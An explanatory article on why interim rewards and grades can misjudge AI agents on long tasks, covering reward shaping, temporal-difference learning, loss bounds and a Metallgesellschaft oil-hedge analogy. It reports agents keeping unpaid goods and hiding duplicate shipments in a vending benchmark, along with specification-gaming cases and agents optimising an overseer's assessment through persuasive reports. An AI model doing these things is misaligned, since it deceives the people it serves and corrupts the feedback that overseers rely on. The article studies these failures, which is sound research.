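# When short-horizon feedback misjudges an AI agent's long-horizon competence

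## What is a chain of short-horizon feedback, and why judge AI agents by one?

A chain of short-horizon feedback is a series of scores, each covering a brief stretch of a long task, which developers use to train or grade an AI agent before they know how the whole task turns out. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees some of their effects. Most current agents run on large language models and act by writing messages and operating tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Developers want agents that make good decisions over months or years, but they can seldom wait that long to judge the decisions, so they score the agent as it works.

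Suppose an agent runs a small shop for a year and its developer scores it every Sunday. The horizon is the time, or the number of steps, over which consequences count. It is a year for the shop and a week for each Sunday score. A reward is a number that the agent learns to increase during training. An outcome reward is a single reward given at the end, in this case for the money then in the shop's account. An interim score is any reward or grade that comes before the final result. A surrogate is an interim score used in place of the long-term result, as the first month's sales might be used in place of the year's profit.

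In week 3 the agent pays $900 to move to a cheaper supplier, which saves it $40 a week from week 4. Over the remaining 49 weeks the savings come to $1,960, so the move leaves the shop $1,060 better off, but it lowers week 3's profit by $900. From the same weekly figures, a near-sighted learner, which maximises only the next reward, would learn to refuse the deal, while a far-sighted learner, which maximises the sum of all rewards to the end of the task, would learn to take it. So weekly scoring is not a mistake in itself, and under known conditions short-term rewards add up to the long-term result.

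### Why not wait for the result?

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, considers training a model by letting it act, waiting a year, and rewarding it according to the company's profit. Carlsmith objects that "there isn't enough time". Running a thousand shops at once doesn't remove the delay, because all the results arrive at the end of the same year. Training goes in rounds, in which the agent acts, collects its rewards, changes a little and acts again, so ten rounds would take a decade.

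The model would also be out of date by the time it was graded. Andon Labs fits a trend line through the best scores on *Vending-Bench 2*, its test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business, and finds them rising by $822 a month. On that trend, if a developer froze a model in January and tested it for a real year, the best models would be nearly $10,000 ahead by the time the result arrived, on a test where the top score is about $15,500.

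A simulation can test an agent on a long task without the long wait. In Vending-Bench 2, each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year, which ends early if it fails to pay the vending machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, while Andon Labs estimates roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. But a few simulated years may not be enough to rank two agents. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished $245 apart, and each average has a margin of error of more than $1,000. Someone also has to write the simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

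Running a simulated year faster does not solve the other difficulty, credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions contributed to a result. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some mistakes do no harm until much later. In *YC-Bench* (2026), where an agent runs a simulated startup for a year, the agent can see only its last 20 turns and must keep notes on everything older. If it forgets to write down that a client is dishonest, the omission harms it when the client comes back.

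Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, explains what a common training method called GRPO does with a single final reward. The developer runs the same task several times, and every action in a run gets the same credit:

credit = (this run's final reward) − (the average final reward of all the runs)

Suppose four runs of the shop end with $5,000, $7,000, $8,000 and $12,000. The average is $8,000, so every action in the best run gets a credit of +4,000, even the blunders, and every action in the worst run gets −3,000, even the supplier deal if the agent made it in that run. Over enough runs the luck should average out, but that takes many runs. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task, and cites experiments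 in which agents trained this way fell into repetitive behaviour. The factor of 100 comes from a scaling argument that treats noise as variance. If 100 equally important decisions affect the result independently, each accounts for a hundredth of the variance. In standard deviations the factor would be ten. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, makes the same general point that feedback from the outcome alone becomes sparser and noisier per step as the horizon grows.

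Sometimes no number of runs is enough to tell whether an action is a good idea on average. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which we can apply to the shop. Suppose a rival shop closes in a random half of the weeks, the agent raises its prices in exactly those weeks, and the shop meets its profit target every week. The rival does not appear in the log. Two cases could produce this log. In the first, high prices would have met the target every week, and low prices would have missed it whenever the rival was closed. In the second, low prices would have met the target every week, and high prices would have missed it whenever the rival was open. Raising prices is on average a good idea in the first case and a bad one in the second, yet the logs are identical. To tell the cases apart, the developer would have to restore the shop to the same moment and try both prices, which is possible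 in a simulation but hardly ever in a real business.

### Training on the scores and ranking by them

Developers use interim scores for two purposes, and an error does different damage in each. In training, the scores change the agent. A developer who rewards each week's profit and nothing later will push the agent towards refusing supplier deals, and the agent will go on refusing them after training ends. Agents in training also tend to find behaviour that a score rewards too highly. Earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want is called reward hacking. It can happen with outcome rewards too, because a score based only on the final balance counts dishonest gains the same as honest savings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes GPT-6 Sol keeping goods it had not paid for and Grok 4.7 hiding duplicate shipments as a written policy.

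In evaluation, misleading feedback leads the developer to the wrong conclusion but doesn't change the agent. Suppose a second agent runs an identical shop but keeps the old supplier. Its total profit is higher from week 3 until the end of week 26, when the first agent's savings reach $920 and exceed the cost of switching. A developer who stops the comparison before then will choose the worse agent. An error that lowered both scores equally would do no harm here, since only their ranking matters.

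A recent test with real money has this shape. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the ranking by average profit:

| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

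The winner sold nothing, and all fifteen businesses lost money, so an agent that had left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten them all. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs remarked that Astra's case for doing nothing was based more on pessimism than on data. Profit is the outcome reward for a 77-hour contest, so the ranking is correct for that contest. But if the question is which agent would run the better business for a year, the same profit figure is an interim score taken after less than one per cent of the time. Three days of accounts cannot show whether Fable's advertising would have built up trade or gone on losing money.

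### Three kinds of interim score

Some interim scores are measured partial results, such as the week's profit or the number of sales. They are hard to dispute because they involve no prediction, but they leave out whatever has not happened yet. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a Stockholm café that an agent had run since mid-April. By 12 May it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. The people behind the experiment hoped that set-up costs explained the figures. The cash balance does not show which spending could still pay off, as the work of getting permits for outdoor seating could well do, and which probably would not, such as the purchase of 3,000 rubber gloves.

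A value estimate is a prediction, made partway through a run, of how well the run will turn out. If the developer expects a final balance of $8,000 before the supplier deal and $9,060 after it, the deal earns a score of +1,060 in week 3, before the savings arrive. The prediction may come from a second model trained on earlier runs. In a simulation, the developer can also copy the shop's current state, run it forward to December several times and average the results. *TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools to look for an answer. It estimates the value of the position before and after each tool call, credits the call with the change, and keeps a check of the final answer as an anchor. Agents trained this way started improving earlier than agents trained on the outcome alone. Unlike a shop, those tasks have a final answer that a program can check as soon as the agent gives it.

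The third kind is approval from an overseer, a person or another model that reads the week's log and grades the decisions. Carlsmith discusses a version in which the overseer rewards short-term behaviour that seems to lead to the long-term results the company wants, and points out that the agent may learn to optimise the assessment instead of the profit. If the overseer judges well and resists manipulation, an agent that pursues long-term profit does as well in its reviews, because it wastes no effort thinking about the reviewer. But even a careful overseer may approve a plan that looks likely to make the company successful in three years and also does harm to outsiders that nobody can see yet. A reward given after three years could take account of that harm.

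It can be hard to tell whether feedback is prediction or approval. For example, developers often use a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's work. Its scores are value estimates if they trained it on how often runs succeed from a given step onwards, but approval if they trained it on people's opinions of what a good step looks like.

### One barrel of oil

A similar problem arises in finance. On 1 January a dealer promises to deliver one barrel of oil at the end of March for $62. The dealer owns no oil, so it would lose money if the price rose. The usual protection is a futures contract, an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell later at a price fixed now, with gains and losses paid daily. Suppose that only one-month contracts are easy to trade. The dealer buys one, replaces it when it expires, and does the same again a month later. Protecting a long commitment with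 short contracts, each replaced as it expires, is called a rolling hedge. The hedge ratio, the size of the hedge divided by the size of the commitment, is one here because the dealer holds one barrel of futures for the one barrel promised.

The dealer buys the January contract at $60, and by the end of the month oil has fallen to $54. The exchange revalues the position at current prices every day (marking to market) and demands cash to cover losses while the position is still open (a margin call), so the dealer has already paid out $6. The promise to the customer has become more valuable, since the dealer can now hope to buy the barrel more cheaply and still collect $62, but that gain brings in no cash until the end of March.

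The February contract costs $54.50, 50 cents more than oil that day, and oil ends the month at $57, a gain of $2.50. The March contract costs $57.50 and oil ends at $63, a gain of $5.50. Over three months the futures have made $2. The dealer buys a barrel for $63 and delivers it for $62, making $1 overall. If each new contract had cost the same as oil that day, the profit would have been $2, the difference between the promised $62 and the $60 price of the first contract. The two 50-cent gaps reduced the profit by $1, and nobody knew their size in January.

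The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines the basis as the difference between a commodity's current price and its nearest futures price. Basis risk is the risk that the hedge and the commitment do not move in value together, and here it comes from the unknown gaps. These gaps can also favour the dealer. Metallgesellschaft, a German conglomerate that lost almost $1.5 billion on a rolling oil hedge in 1993, had counted on gaps in its favour, according to Penn State's *Case Study 3*.

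The parallels with the shop are these:

| Rolling hedge | Agent with weekly scores |
|---|---|
| Daily settlement of gains and losses | Step reward, here the Sunday score |
| Renewal of the contract | Start of the next scoring period |
| Cash reserve for margin calls | Trial budget |
| Basis risk | Weekly scores and the year's result drift apart |

A dealer with only $5 in reserve would have failed in January because of a hedge that made money by March. A shop agent with a trial budget of $800 could not have paid for the new supplier.

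Hedging differs from training in its purpose, which is to reduce risk. If the futures lose $6 while the promise gains $6, the hedge has worked, and the dealer has no reason to ask which decision deserves the credit. A trainer wants to identify good decisions, so scores that cancelled out every week would be useless. The scores need to differ between good decisions and bad ones.

Prices and scores also come from different sources. Many traders set the price of oil with their own money at stake, and the dealer can buy or sell at that price. A trainer's scores may come from one model, and nobody is offering to pay the $9,060 that the model predicts for December. If that model reads the agent's weekly reports, the agent might be able to raise its score by writing persuasively, whereas a dealer in one barrel cannot raise the oil price that way.

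## When do short-term rewards add up to the long-term result?

Suppose an agent works on a three-month project, and its developer keeps an estimate of what the finished project will be worth. The estimate is 40 at the start, 25 after one month and 70 after two, and the project turns out to be worth 100. If each month's reward is the change in the estimate, with the real result taking the place of a last estimate, the rewards are −15, +45 and +30. They sum to 60, which is the result minus the opening estimate:

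(25 − 40) + (70 − 25) + (100 − 70) = 100 − 40 = 60

Each middle estimate is added in one month's reward and subtracted in the next, so it cancels. If the developer's middle estimates had been 90 and 10, the rewards would have been +50, −80 and +90, which also sum to 60. The middle estimates cancel over any number of periods. The agent cannot change the opening estimate, so two runs from the same starting point differ in total reward by exactly as much as they differ in result. An agent that maximises total reward therefore also maximises the result, even if the monthly estimates are poor.

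Many tasks bring in cash before they end. In these tasks, the reward for a period is the cash that came in plus the change in the estimate of what is still to come. The supplier deal's reward of +1,060 in week 3 combines $900 less in cash with $1,960 more in expected savings.

The cancelling fails if a month opens at a different figure from the previous month's close. Suppose one model closes the first month at 25 and another opens the second month at 35. The rewards are then −15, +35 and +30, which sum to 50. The two 50-cent gaps between contracts caused the same problem for the oil dealer. Gaps that are consistently in the same direction add up instead of averaging out. In training, a gap that is identical in every run is harmless because it doesn't change how the runs rank. Gaps are harmful when the agent can influence them. If persuasive reports raise the closing model's figure more than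 the opening model's, the agent can gain the difference in reward every month.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state the agent can be in. Developers often add rewards for progress to a task whose real reward comes late, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out their scheme. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, and pays the agent an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

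F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, so γ = 1 means no discounting. The theorem is that, under standard conditions, any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them. This is true whether the potential reflects real insight into the task or is filled with random numbers. Conversely, any other form of extra reward will change the best policy in at least some tasks.

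The proof is the cancelling sum again, with discounts. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a run of N steps. The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁). The second step contributes −Φ(s₁), but it comes one step later, so the discount turns it into −γΦ(s₁) and the two cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, which leaves:

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

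We can check this on the project with γ = 0.9. Suppose the potentials are 40, 25 and 70, with zero at the end, and the real result of 100 arrives as a reward in the last month. The monthly rewards are then 0.9 × 25 − 40 = −17.5, 0.9 × 70 − 25 = 38, and 100 + 0 − 70 = 30. After discounting, they sum to −17.5 + 34.2 + 24.3 = 41. Without shaping, the discounted total would be 0.81 × 100 = 81, which differs from 41 by the starting potential of 40.

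Shaping lowers the total reward from a given state by that state's potential, whichever action the agent takes, so the best action stays the best. This relies on the final term being zero, which isn't guaranteed in tasks that end.

### What happens at the end of a task

Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should take the second exit. With shaping, though, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent learns to take the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the first yields 990 and the second 109.9.

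The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the fault back one step, because nothing then cancels the potential of the state before the exit. If one run ends in a state and another passes through it, only the first needs a potential of zero there, and the second can use the ordinary potential.

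In the project, the last reward is 100 + 0 − 70 = 30 because the final potential is set to zero. Setting it to zero and rewarding the real result is equivalent to replacing the last estimate with the result. If a developer instead rewards the last estimate, because the result is late or hard to measure, the total reward still includes an estimate that depends on the agent's actions and that no later reward will correct.

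The theorem applies to the task as the developer has defined it, which may be shorter than the task the developer cares about. Suppose training runs of the shop stop at week 20. By then the new supplier has saved the shop $680, less than the $900 it cost, so with a final potential of zero even a far-sighted learner will learn to refuse the deal, which is the right policy for a 20-week shop. To make the agent act for the whole year, the developer would have to credit the agent at the cutoff with the $1,280 of savings still to come, and the quality of the policy would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

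### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and did not penalize it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal, loses no points for moving away, and earns 100 points for arriving. From 100 metres away, riding straight to the goal earns 200 points. On a circular path 30 metres across, the bicycle gets 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away, so each lap earns 30 points. Seven laps earn 210 points, more than riding to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

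If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle still gains 30 points on the way in but loses 30 on the way out, so a lap earns nothing. This holds for any loop and any potential, because a loop ends in the state where it began. Grześ describes the same fault in other early shaping experiments, where the designers gave a reward in some area but did not penalise leaving it, so the agent could collect more reward by returning repeatedly.

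*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a later case from the video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy was then to go in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Rewarding changes in a potential that rose with the boat's position along the course would have given no net reward for circling.

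The shop agent could fail in the same way if its developer rewarded it for clearing a backlog of customer complaints without penalizing it for letting one build up. An agent that has to accept a setback to do well later regains the points it lost once it recovers, so the penalty for going backwards is less harsh than it may look. The project agent lost 15 points when the estimate fell from 40 to 25, and got them back as part of the 45 it gained when the estimate recovered.

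### Learning the estimates from each other

So far the estimates have come from the developer. Temporal difference learning is a method by which a program learns them from experience, using each estimate to correct the one before it and the final result to correct the last. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for getting long-range forecasts from models that care only about prompt rewards, gives the standard update rule:

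V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for state s, r is the reward received on the way to the next state s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. For the project, take α = 0.5 and γ = 1. No real reward arrives before the end. One run then goes like this:

1. The project starts, and the stored estimate for that stage is 40.
2. A month passes. The stored estimate for the new stage is 25, so the prediction error is 25 − 40 = −15.
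3. The program moves the starting estimate by half the error, from 40 to 32.5.
4. Another month passes and the stored estimate is 70. The error is +45, and the month-1 estimate rises from 25 to 47.5.
5. The project ends at 100. The error is +30, and the month-2 estimate rises from 70 to 85.

If later projects take the same course and also end at 100, the estimates change as follows:

| | At the start | After month 1 | After month 2 |
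|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | 40 | 25 | 70 |
| After run 1 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 85 |
| After run 2 | 40 | 66.3 | 92.5 |
| After run 3 | 53.1 | 79.4 | 96.3 |

The starting estimate moved the wrong way in run 1 because it was updated toward a month-1 estimate that was too low. The real result first affects the month-2 estimate in run 1, the month-1 estimate in run 2 and the starting estimate in run 3. The month-2 estimate comes within one point of 100 after five runs, and the starting estimate after twelve. Because the result reaches only one stage further back with each run, this simple version would be slow over a year of weekly stages.

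With this method, a developer can learn from a new run before it ends. Once many projects have passed through the month-2 stage and finished, the estimate at that stage is reliable. When a new project reaches that stage, the developer can use the estimate to correct the earlier ones immediately, a month before the result is known. This is a real gain for a developer who can't wait a year, but it requires finished runs from the past.

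The program needs the final result to learn accurate estimates. If all three estimates were 40 and the program never received the final result of any project, every prediction error would be zero and the estimates would stay at 40. Arun points out that without a check against the truth at the last step, a forecasting model could predict anything as long as its predictions were consistent with each other.

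The prediction errors in the first run, −15, +45 and +30, match the rewards at the beginning of this section because the bracket in the update rule is the real reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is the value estimate. The agent can therefore use the same number to correct the estimate and to judge whether its last action turned out better or worse than expected.

### Far-sighted and near-sighted learners

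The cancelling sum's guarantee applies to the total reward, which only a far-sighted learner maximises. Suppose an agent must choose between plan A, which will end at 100, and plan B, which will end at 60. The opening estimate is 40, and the agent receives one reward halfway and one at the end.

| | Plan A: halfway estimate and rewards | Plan B: halfway estimate and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 100: +60, then 0 | 60: +20, then 0 |
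| Wrong estimates | 50: +10, then +50 | 70: +30, then −10 |

A far-sighted learner gets a total of 60 from plan A and 20 from plan B in both rows, so it learns to choose A. A near-sighted learner counts only the halfway reward. With accurate estimates, it also chooses A. With the wrong estimates, it chooses B, because B's halfway reward is 30 and A's is 10, and it ends up 40 worse off. B's final reward of −10 would have exposed the mistake, but a near-sighted learner doesn't count that reward against the earlier choice.

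Wrong estimates still slow a far-sighted learner. Wiewiora compares two learners that use Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its Q-values start higher by the potential of each state. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections at every step, and for the usual ways of choosing actions they also behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess, which later experience overwrites. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while optimistic ones keep the growth polynomial if actions have predictable effects.

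Far-sighted learning is also noisy. In the project, a far-sighted learner credits the second month's decision with everything from then on, 45 + 30 = 75, though the 30 may have had nothing to do with that decision. A near-sighted learner credits it with only 45, which isn't affected by luck in the third month but can be distorted by an error in the month-2 estimate. Some methods, such as GRPO, don't use the interim scores. GRPO compares each run's total with the average, and the interim scores lower every total by the same opening estimate, so the credits are the same with or without them. To benefit from the interim scores, the trainer has to credit an action only with rewards that come after it.

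So a near-sighted learner is worth wanting when the estimates are right, and if they are exactly right, it will still find the best policy. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out that if the potential is the true value function, the value of the reshaped task is zero everywhere. The best action in any state then earns zero on average, and every worse action earns less, so the next reward already accounts for all the long-term consequences.

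The value estimates in that argument are "right" only if they match what the best possible policy would achieve from each state. Temporal difference learning, in the form above, estimates what the agent that produced the runs would achieve. If that agent tends to quarrel with new suppliers, the estimate after a change of supplier will be low, and a near-sighted learner will avoid a deal that a more competent agent could have used well. The usual solution is to improve the agent a little, learn new estimates from its runs and repeat, so that the agent and the estimates improve together. New estimates are needed because those learned from an earlier agent can undervalue options that only the improved agent can exploit.

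### How much a near-sighted learner can lose

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, put a limit on the damage. Their learner picks the action with the highest sum of next reward and discounted value estimate, which is what a near-sighted learner does when its rewards include potential-based shaping. If no estimate is off by more than ε from the true value, then its expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most:

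2γε / (1 − γ)

The derivation starts with the worst case for a single choice, in which the estimate after the good action is too low by ε and the estimate after the bad action is too high by ε. The learner may then choose the bad action even though it is worse by up to 2γε, where γ appears because the estimates concern the next step. It may make the same mistake at every later step, so the total loss is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

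For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01 = 198, so an error of one point in the estimates can lower the result by up to 198 points. The multiplier grows with the horizon, from 18 at γ = 0.9 to 1,998 at γ = 0.999.

A loss of nearly that size is easy to construct. Suppose a shop's supplier overcharges it by $1.97 a day, and the agent could switch to a fair supplier at no cost. Because the agent can switch at once, having either supplier has the same true value, which we can set to zero. Suppose the agent's estimate of that value is $1 too high for the overcharging supplier and $1 too low for the fair one. With γ = 0.99, staying looks worth −1.97 + 0.99 = −$0.98, and switching looks worth 0 − 0.99 = −$0.99, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice with the same estimates every day, so it never switches, and its discounted loss is 1.97/0.01 = $197.

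Most errors do less harm than this. If every estimate were $10 too high, the agent would make the same choices as with perfect estimates. The harm depends on how much the errors distort comparisons between alternatives, and on whether they recur. A small average error does not guarantee a small loss, though, because the bound depends on the largest error, and an agent seeking high rewards will be drawn to the states that the estimates overrate. The bound also assumes that the agent knows the real rewards exactly. If it can also misjudge those by up to 1, Singh and Yee's bound at γ = 0.99 rises from 198 to 398.

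A developer can't compute ε without the true values, but can measure how far each estimate differs from the best available sum of next reward and next estimate. If that difference is never more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, differences of up to 1 point allow errors of up to 100 points, and the guaranteed limit on the loss becomes 19,800, which is far too loose to be useful in practice. Consistency between estimates is weak evidence that they are right, and the better test is to let runs continue and compare the estimates with what happens. Zhang likewise counts scores from learned critics and model judges as proxies until someone has checked them in a similar way. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that the survey examined in full, 32 include some response to the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

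Lowering γ shrinks the bound but also gives future rewards less weight. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent nearly succeeded. If a goal is worth 100 points and lies 50 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 its discounted value is about half a point, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that half point.

Short-term rewards can be relied on to favour the best long-term policy under these conditions:

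- There is one consistent valuation. Each period opens at the figure at which the last one closed, and the agent pays for every fall in value as well as collecting for every rise. An overseer who grades each week afresh, without subtracting last week's grade, does not meet this condition.
- The chain settles against the real result. When the task ends, the result replaces the last estimate, and the task runs long enough to include the consequences the developer cares about.
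- Either the learner is far-sighted or the estimates are accurate. A far-sighted learner needs enough runs to see through the noise. A near-sighted one needs estimates that rank the alternatives correctly at every choice, and the longer the horizon, the more a repeated error can cost.

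## Was Metallgesellschaft's rolling hedge sound or reckless?

Metallgesellschaft's American oil subsidiary, MG Refining and Marketing, used the same kind of hedge as the dealer with one barrel, but for about 154 million barrels. By the end of 1993, its losses had brought the parent company, then Germany's fourteenth-largest industrial corporation, close to bankruptcy. Economists still disagree about whether the company abandoned a good hedge too early or had made an oversized bet. They disagree largely because they measure risk over different horizons, and the same problem makes it difficult to grade an agent week by week.

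### The promise and the hedge

The subsidiary sold petrol, heating oil and diesel to independent filling stations and fuel distributors at fixed prices, mostly for five or ten years. The prices were $3 to $5 a barrel above the current price of oil, according to *Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study. The amount the company had promised to deliver grew from 43 million barrels in December 1992 to 154 million by the following September. If oil became much more expensive, the company would have to buy at the new price and sell at the fixed one. Customers could also cash out when prices rose and collect half or all of the price difference on every barrel not yet delivered.

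A perfect hedge would have matched each delivery with oil in storage or with a contract for the same date. Storage would probably have cost more than the programme earned. Exchange-traded oil futures ran to about three years at most, with little trading beyond 18 months, and private ten-year contracts would have been almost as expensive as storage. So the company held a barrel of short-dated futures or swaps (similar private contracts) for every barrel it had promised, even those due in 2003, and replaced the contracts as they expired.

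The cost of rolling the hedge depends on the gap between futures and current prices. In backwardation, futures cost less than oil for immediate delivery, and a buyer who keeps renewing short-dated contracts gains as each one's price rises towards the current price. In contango, futures cost more and each renewal loses money. Oil had often been in backwardation, and the company's plan relied on that continuing.

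### The cash crisis of December 1993

Short-dated oil contracts were in contango for most of 1993. In *Reexamining Metallgesellschaft's Hedging Policy*, a master's report from Utah State University, Haddock (2020) finds that the contango on gasoline reached nearly 5 cents a gallon in the worst month. On the 2.9 billion gallons of gasoline the company had promised, that would have cost about $145 million in one month.

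The oil price also fell late in the year. Margin calls on the futures followed and the swaps were coming due, while most of the gain on the customers' contracts would arrive over the next ten years. Rumours of trouble spread in early December. The New York Mercantile Exchange demanded larger deposits, some swap counterparties asked for collateral, and others ended their contracts. The parent's supervisory board dismissed the chief executive, Heinz Schimmelbusch, and told the new managers to sell off the hedge and negotiate a way out of the customers' contracts. Because the company had announced that it would stop hedging, the exchange withdrew the exemption that had let the company hold such large positions, which forced more sales. A $1.9 billion rescue package from 120 creditor banks kept the parent in business.

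Timing was only part of the trouble. Near-term prices had fallen much further than distant ones, so the hedge appeared to have lost more than the promises had gained, and renewing it had also cost money. According to Kuprianov, *Maturity Structure of a Hedge Matters* (Mello and Parsons, 1995) argues that the danger of a cash shortage should have led the company to hedge with long-dated contracts instead. The paper also shows that the programme would have lost huge sums if contango had lasted throughout 1994.

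Auditors put the loss at $1.3 billion, but the economists Christopher Culp and Merton Miller, the programme's best-known defenders, put it at $170 million because they thought the auditors had undervalued the delivery contracts. Nobody traded ten-year heating oil contracts, so no market price could settle the question. The new managers then appear to have released customers from their contracts without asking for payment, which puzzled even critics of the hedge. If Culp and Miller are right about the contracts' value, that decision gave up most of what the hedge had been protecting.

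The two sides also disagree about whether the money had run out. Culp and Miller argue that Deutsche Bank, both a creditor and a large shareholder, should have been willing to keep paying. *Öltermingeschäfte und die Krise der Metallgesellschaft*, a 1997 German analysis, counters that Deutsche Bank and Dresdner Bank did provide a $900 million credit line without delay. Mello and Parsons think the banks had good reason to be reluctant, since the parent had run up a cash deficit of 5.65 billion marks between 1988 and 1993.

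Oil prices began to rise in 1994, soon after the company gave up the hedge. Kuprianov thinks the company could have recovered most or all of its losses by keeping it. But nobody knew in December 1993 which way prices would go, so the later rise doesn't show whether keeping the hedge was a good decision then.

### The argument for one barrel of futures per barrel promised

Culp and Miller defend the one-for-one hedge with a three-period example, which Wahrenburg generalizes to any prices in *Hedging Oil Price Risk*. To put numbers on it, suppose a company promises to deliver one barrel a month for three months at $21. Oil costs $18 today, and each one-month futures contract costs 20 cents more than oil on the day of purchase. The company holds three barrels of futures in the first month, two in the second and one in the third, so the hedge always equals what it still has to deliver. Each cell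 below gives the profit on that month's delivery plus the gain or loss on the futures.

| | Oil falls to $16, then $14, then $17 | Oil rises to $20, then $24, then $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 5.00 − 6.60 = −$1.60 | 1.00 + 5.40 = +$6.40 |
| Month 2 | 7.00 − 4.40 = +$2.60 | −3.00 + 7.60 = +$4.60 |
| Month 3 | 4.00 + 2.80 = +$6.80 | −4.00 + 0.80 = −$3.20 |
| Total | +$7.80 | +$7.80 |

The company makes $7.80 either way. When oil rises by a dollar during month 2, the two remaining barrels cost a dollar more each, and the two barrels of futures gain a dollar each. Ignoring interest, with C for the promised price, S₀ for today's oil price and B for the gap between futures and oil:

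total profit = 3(C − S₀ − 2B)

Like the cancelling sum in the previous section, the formula contains no later oil price. But it does contain B, which the example assumes never changes. Wahrenburg calls this assumption clearly unrealistic, though the argument still holds if B varies from month to month, as long as its average over the whole contract is predictable.

Small changes in that average add up over ten years. If the company delivers one barrel a month for 120 months, it pays the gap once on the first barrel and 120 times on the last, or 60.5 times on average. A gap that is 5 cents a barrel worse than expected each month therefore costs about $3.03 for every barrel sold, which is the entire margin at the lower end of Kuprianov's range. This is basis risk, which a one-for-one hedge does not remove and which grows as the company renews more short contracts.

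Culp and Miller thought it reasonable, given the history of oil, to expect the gap to stay favourable. Franklin Edwards and Michael Canter, two of the hedge's critics, point out that soybeans and copper were both in backwardation from 1965 to 1975 and then mostly in contango for the next ten years. A rolling hedge in either market would have lost money in the second decade after making money in the first. The past was a poor guide in oil products too. Haddock finds that gasoline was in backwardation in 65 per cent of months between January 1988 and November 1991, but in only 15 per cent during the ten years from December 1991.

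The company may have made its own renewals more expensive. By the end of September 1993 it held 16 per cent of all open contracts in the exchange's oil markets, and other traders knew that it would have to sell its expiring contracts each month and buy later ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *Re-examining the Metallgesellschaft affair and its implication for oil traders* (2001) argues that these traders sold ahead of it, pushing down the price of the expiring contract and helping to put the market into contango. The article cites speculators' large bets against crude oil and price dips around the expiry dates, but acknowledges that the contango may have started for other reasons. Historical prices show what a small hedger would have earned, but may overstate what one this large would have.

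### The argument for half a barrel

Edwards and Canter compared changes in long-dated and short-dated oil futures prices and found that the long-dated price moved about half as much. Full storage tanks in December, for example, can lower the price for January without much affecting the price for 2003.

Suppose the near price falls by $4 and the distant price by $2. A promise to deliver one barrel at the distant date gains $2. A hedger with one barrel of near futures loses $4 on them and ends up $2 worse off. Without the futures, the hedger would be $2 better off, and with half a barrel would break even. So when the distant price moves half as much as the near one, a full hedge leaves as much risk as no hedge, but in the opposite direction. If the distant price moves less than half as much, the full hedge is riskier than no hedge. After an adjustment for the years that would pass before the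 gains on deliveries arrived, Edwards and Canter's best hedge for 160 million barrels was only 61 million, a ratio of 0.38.

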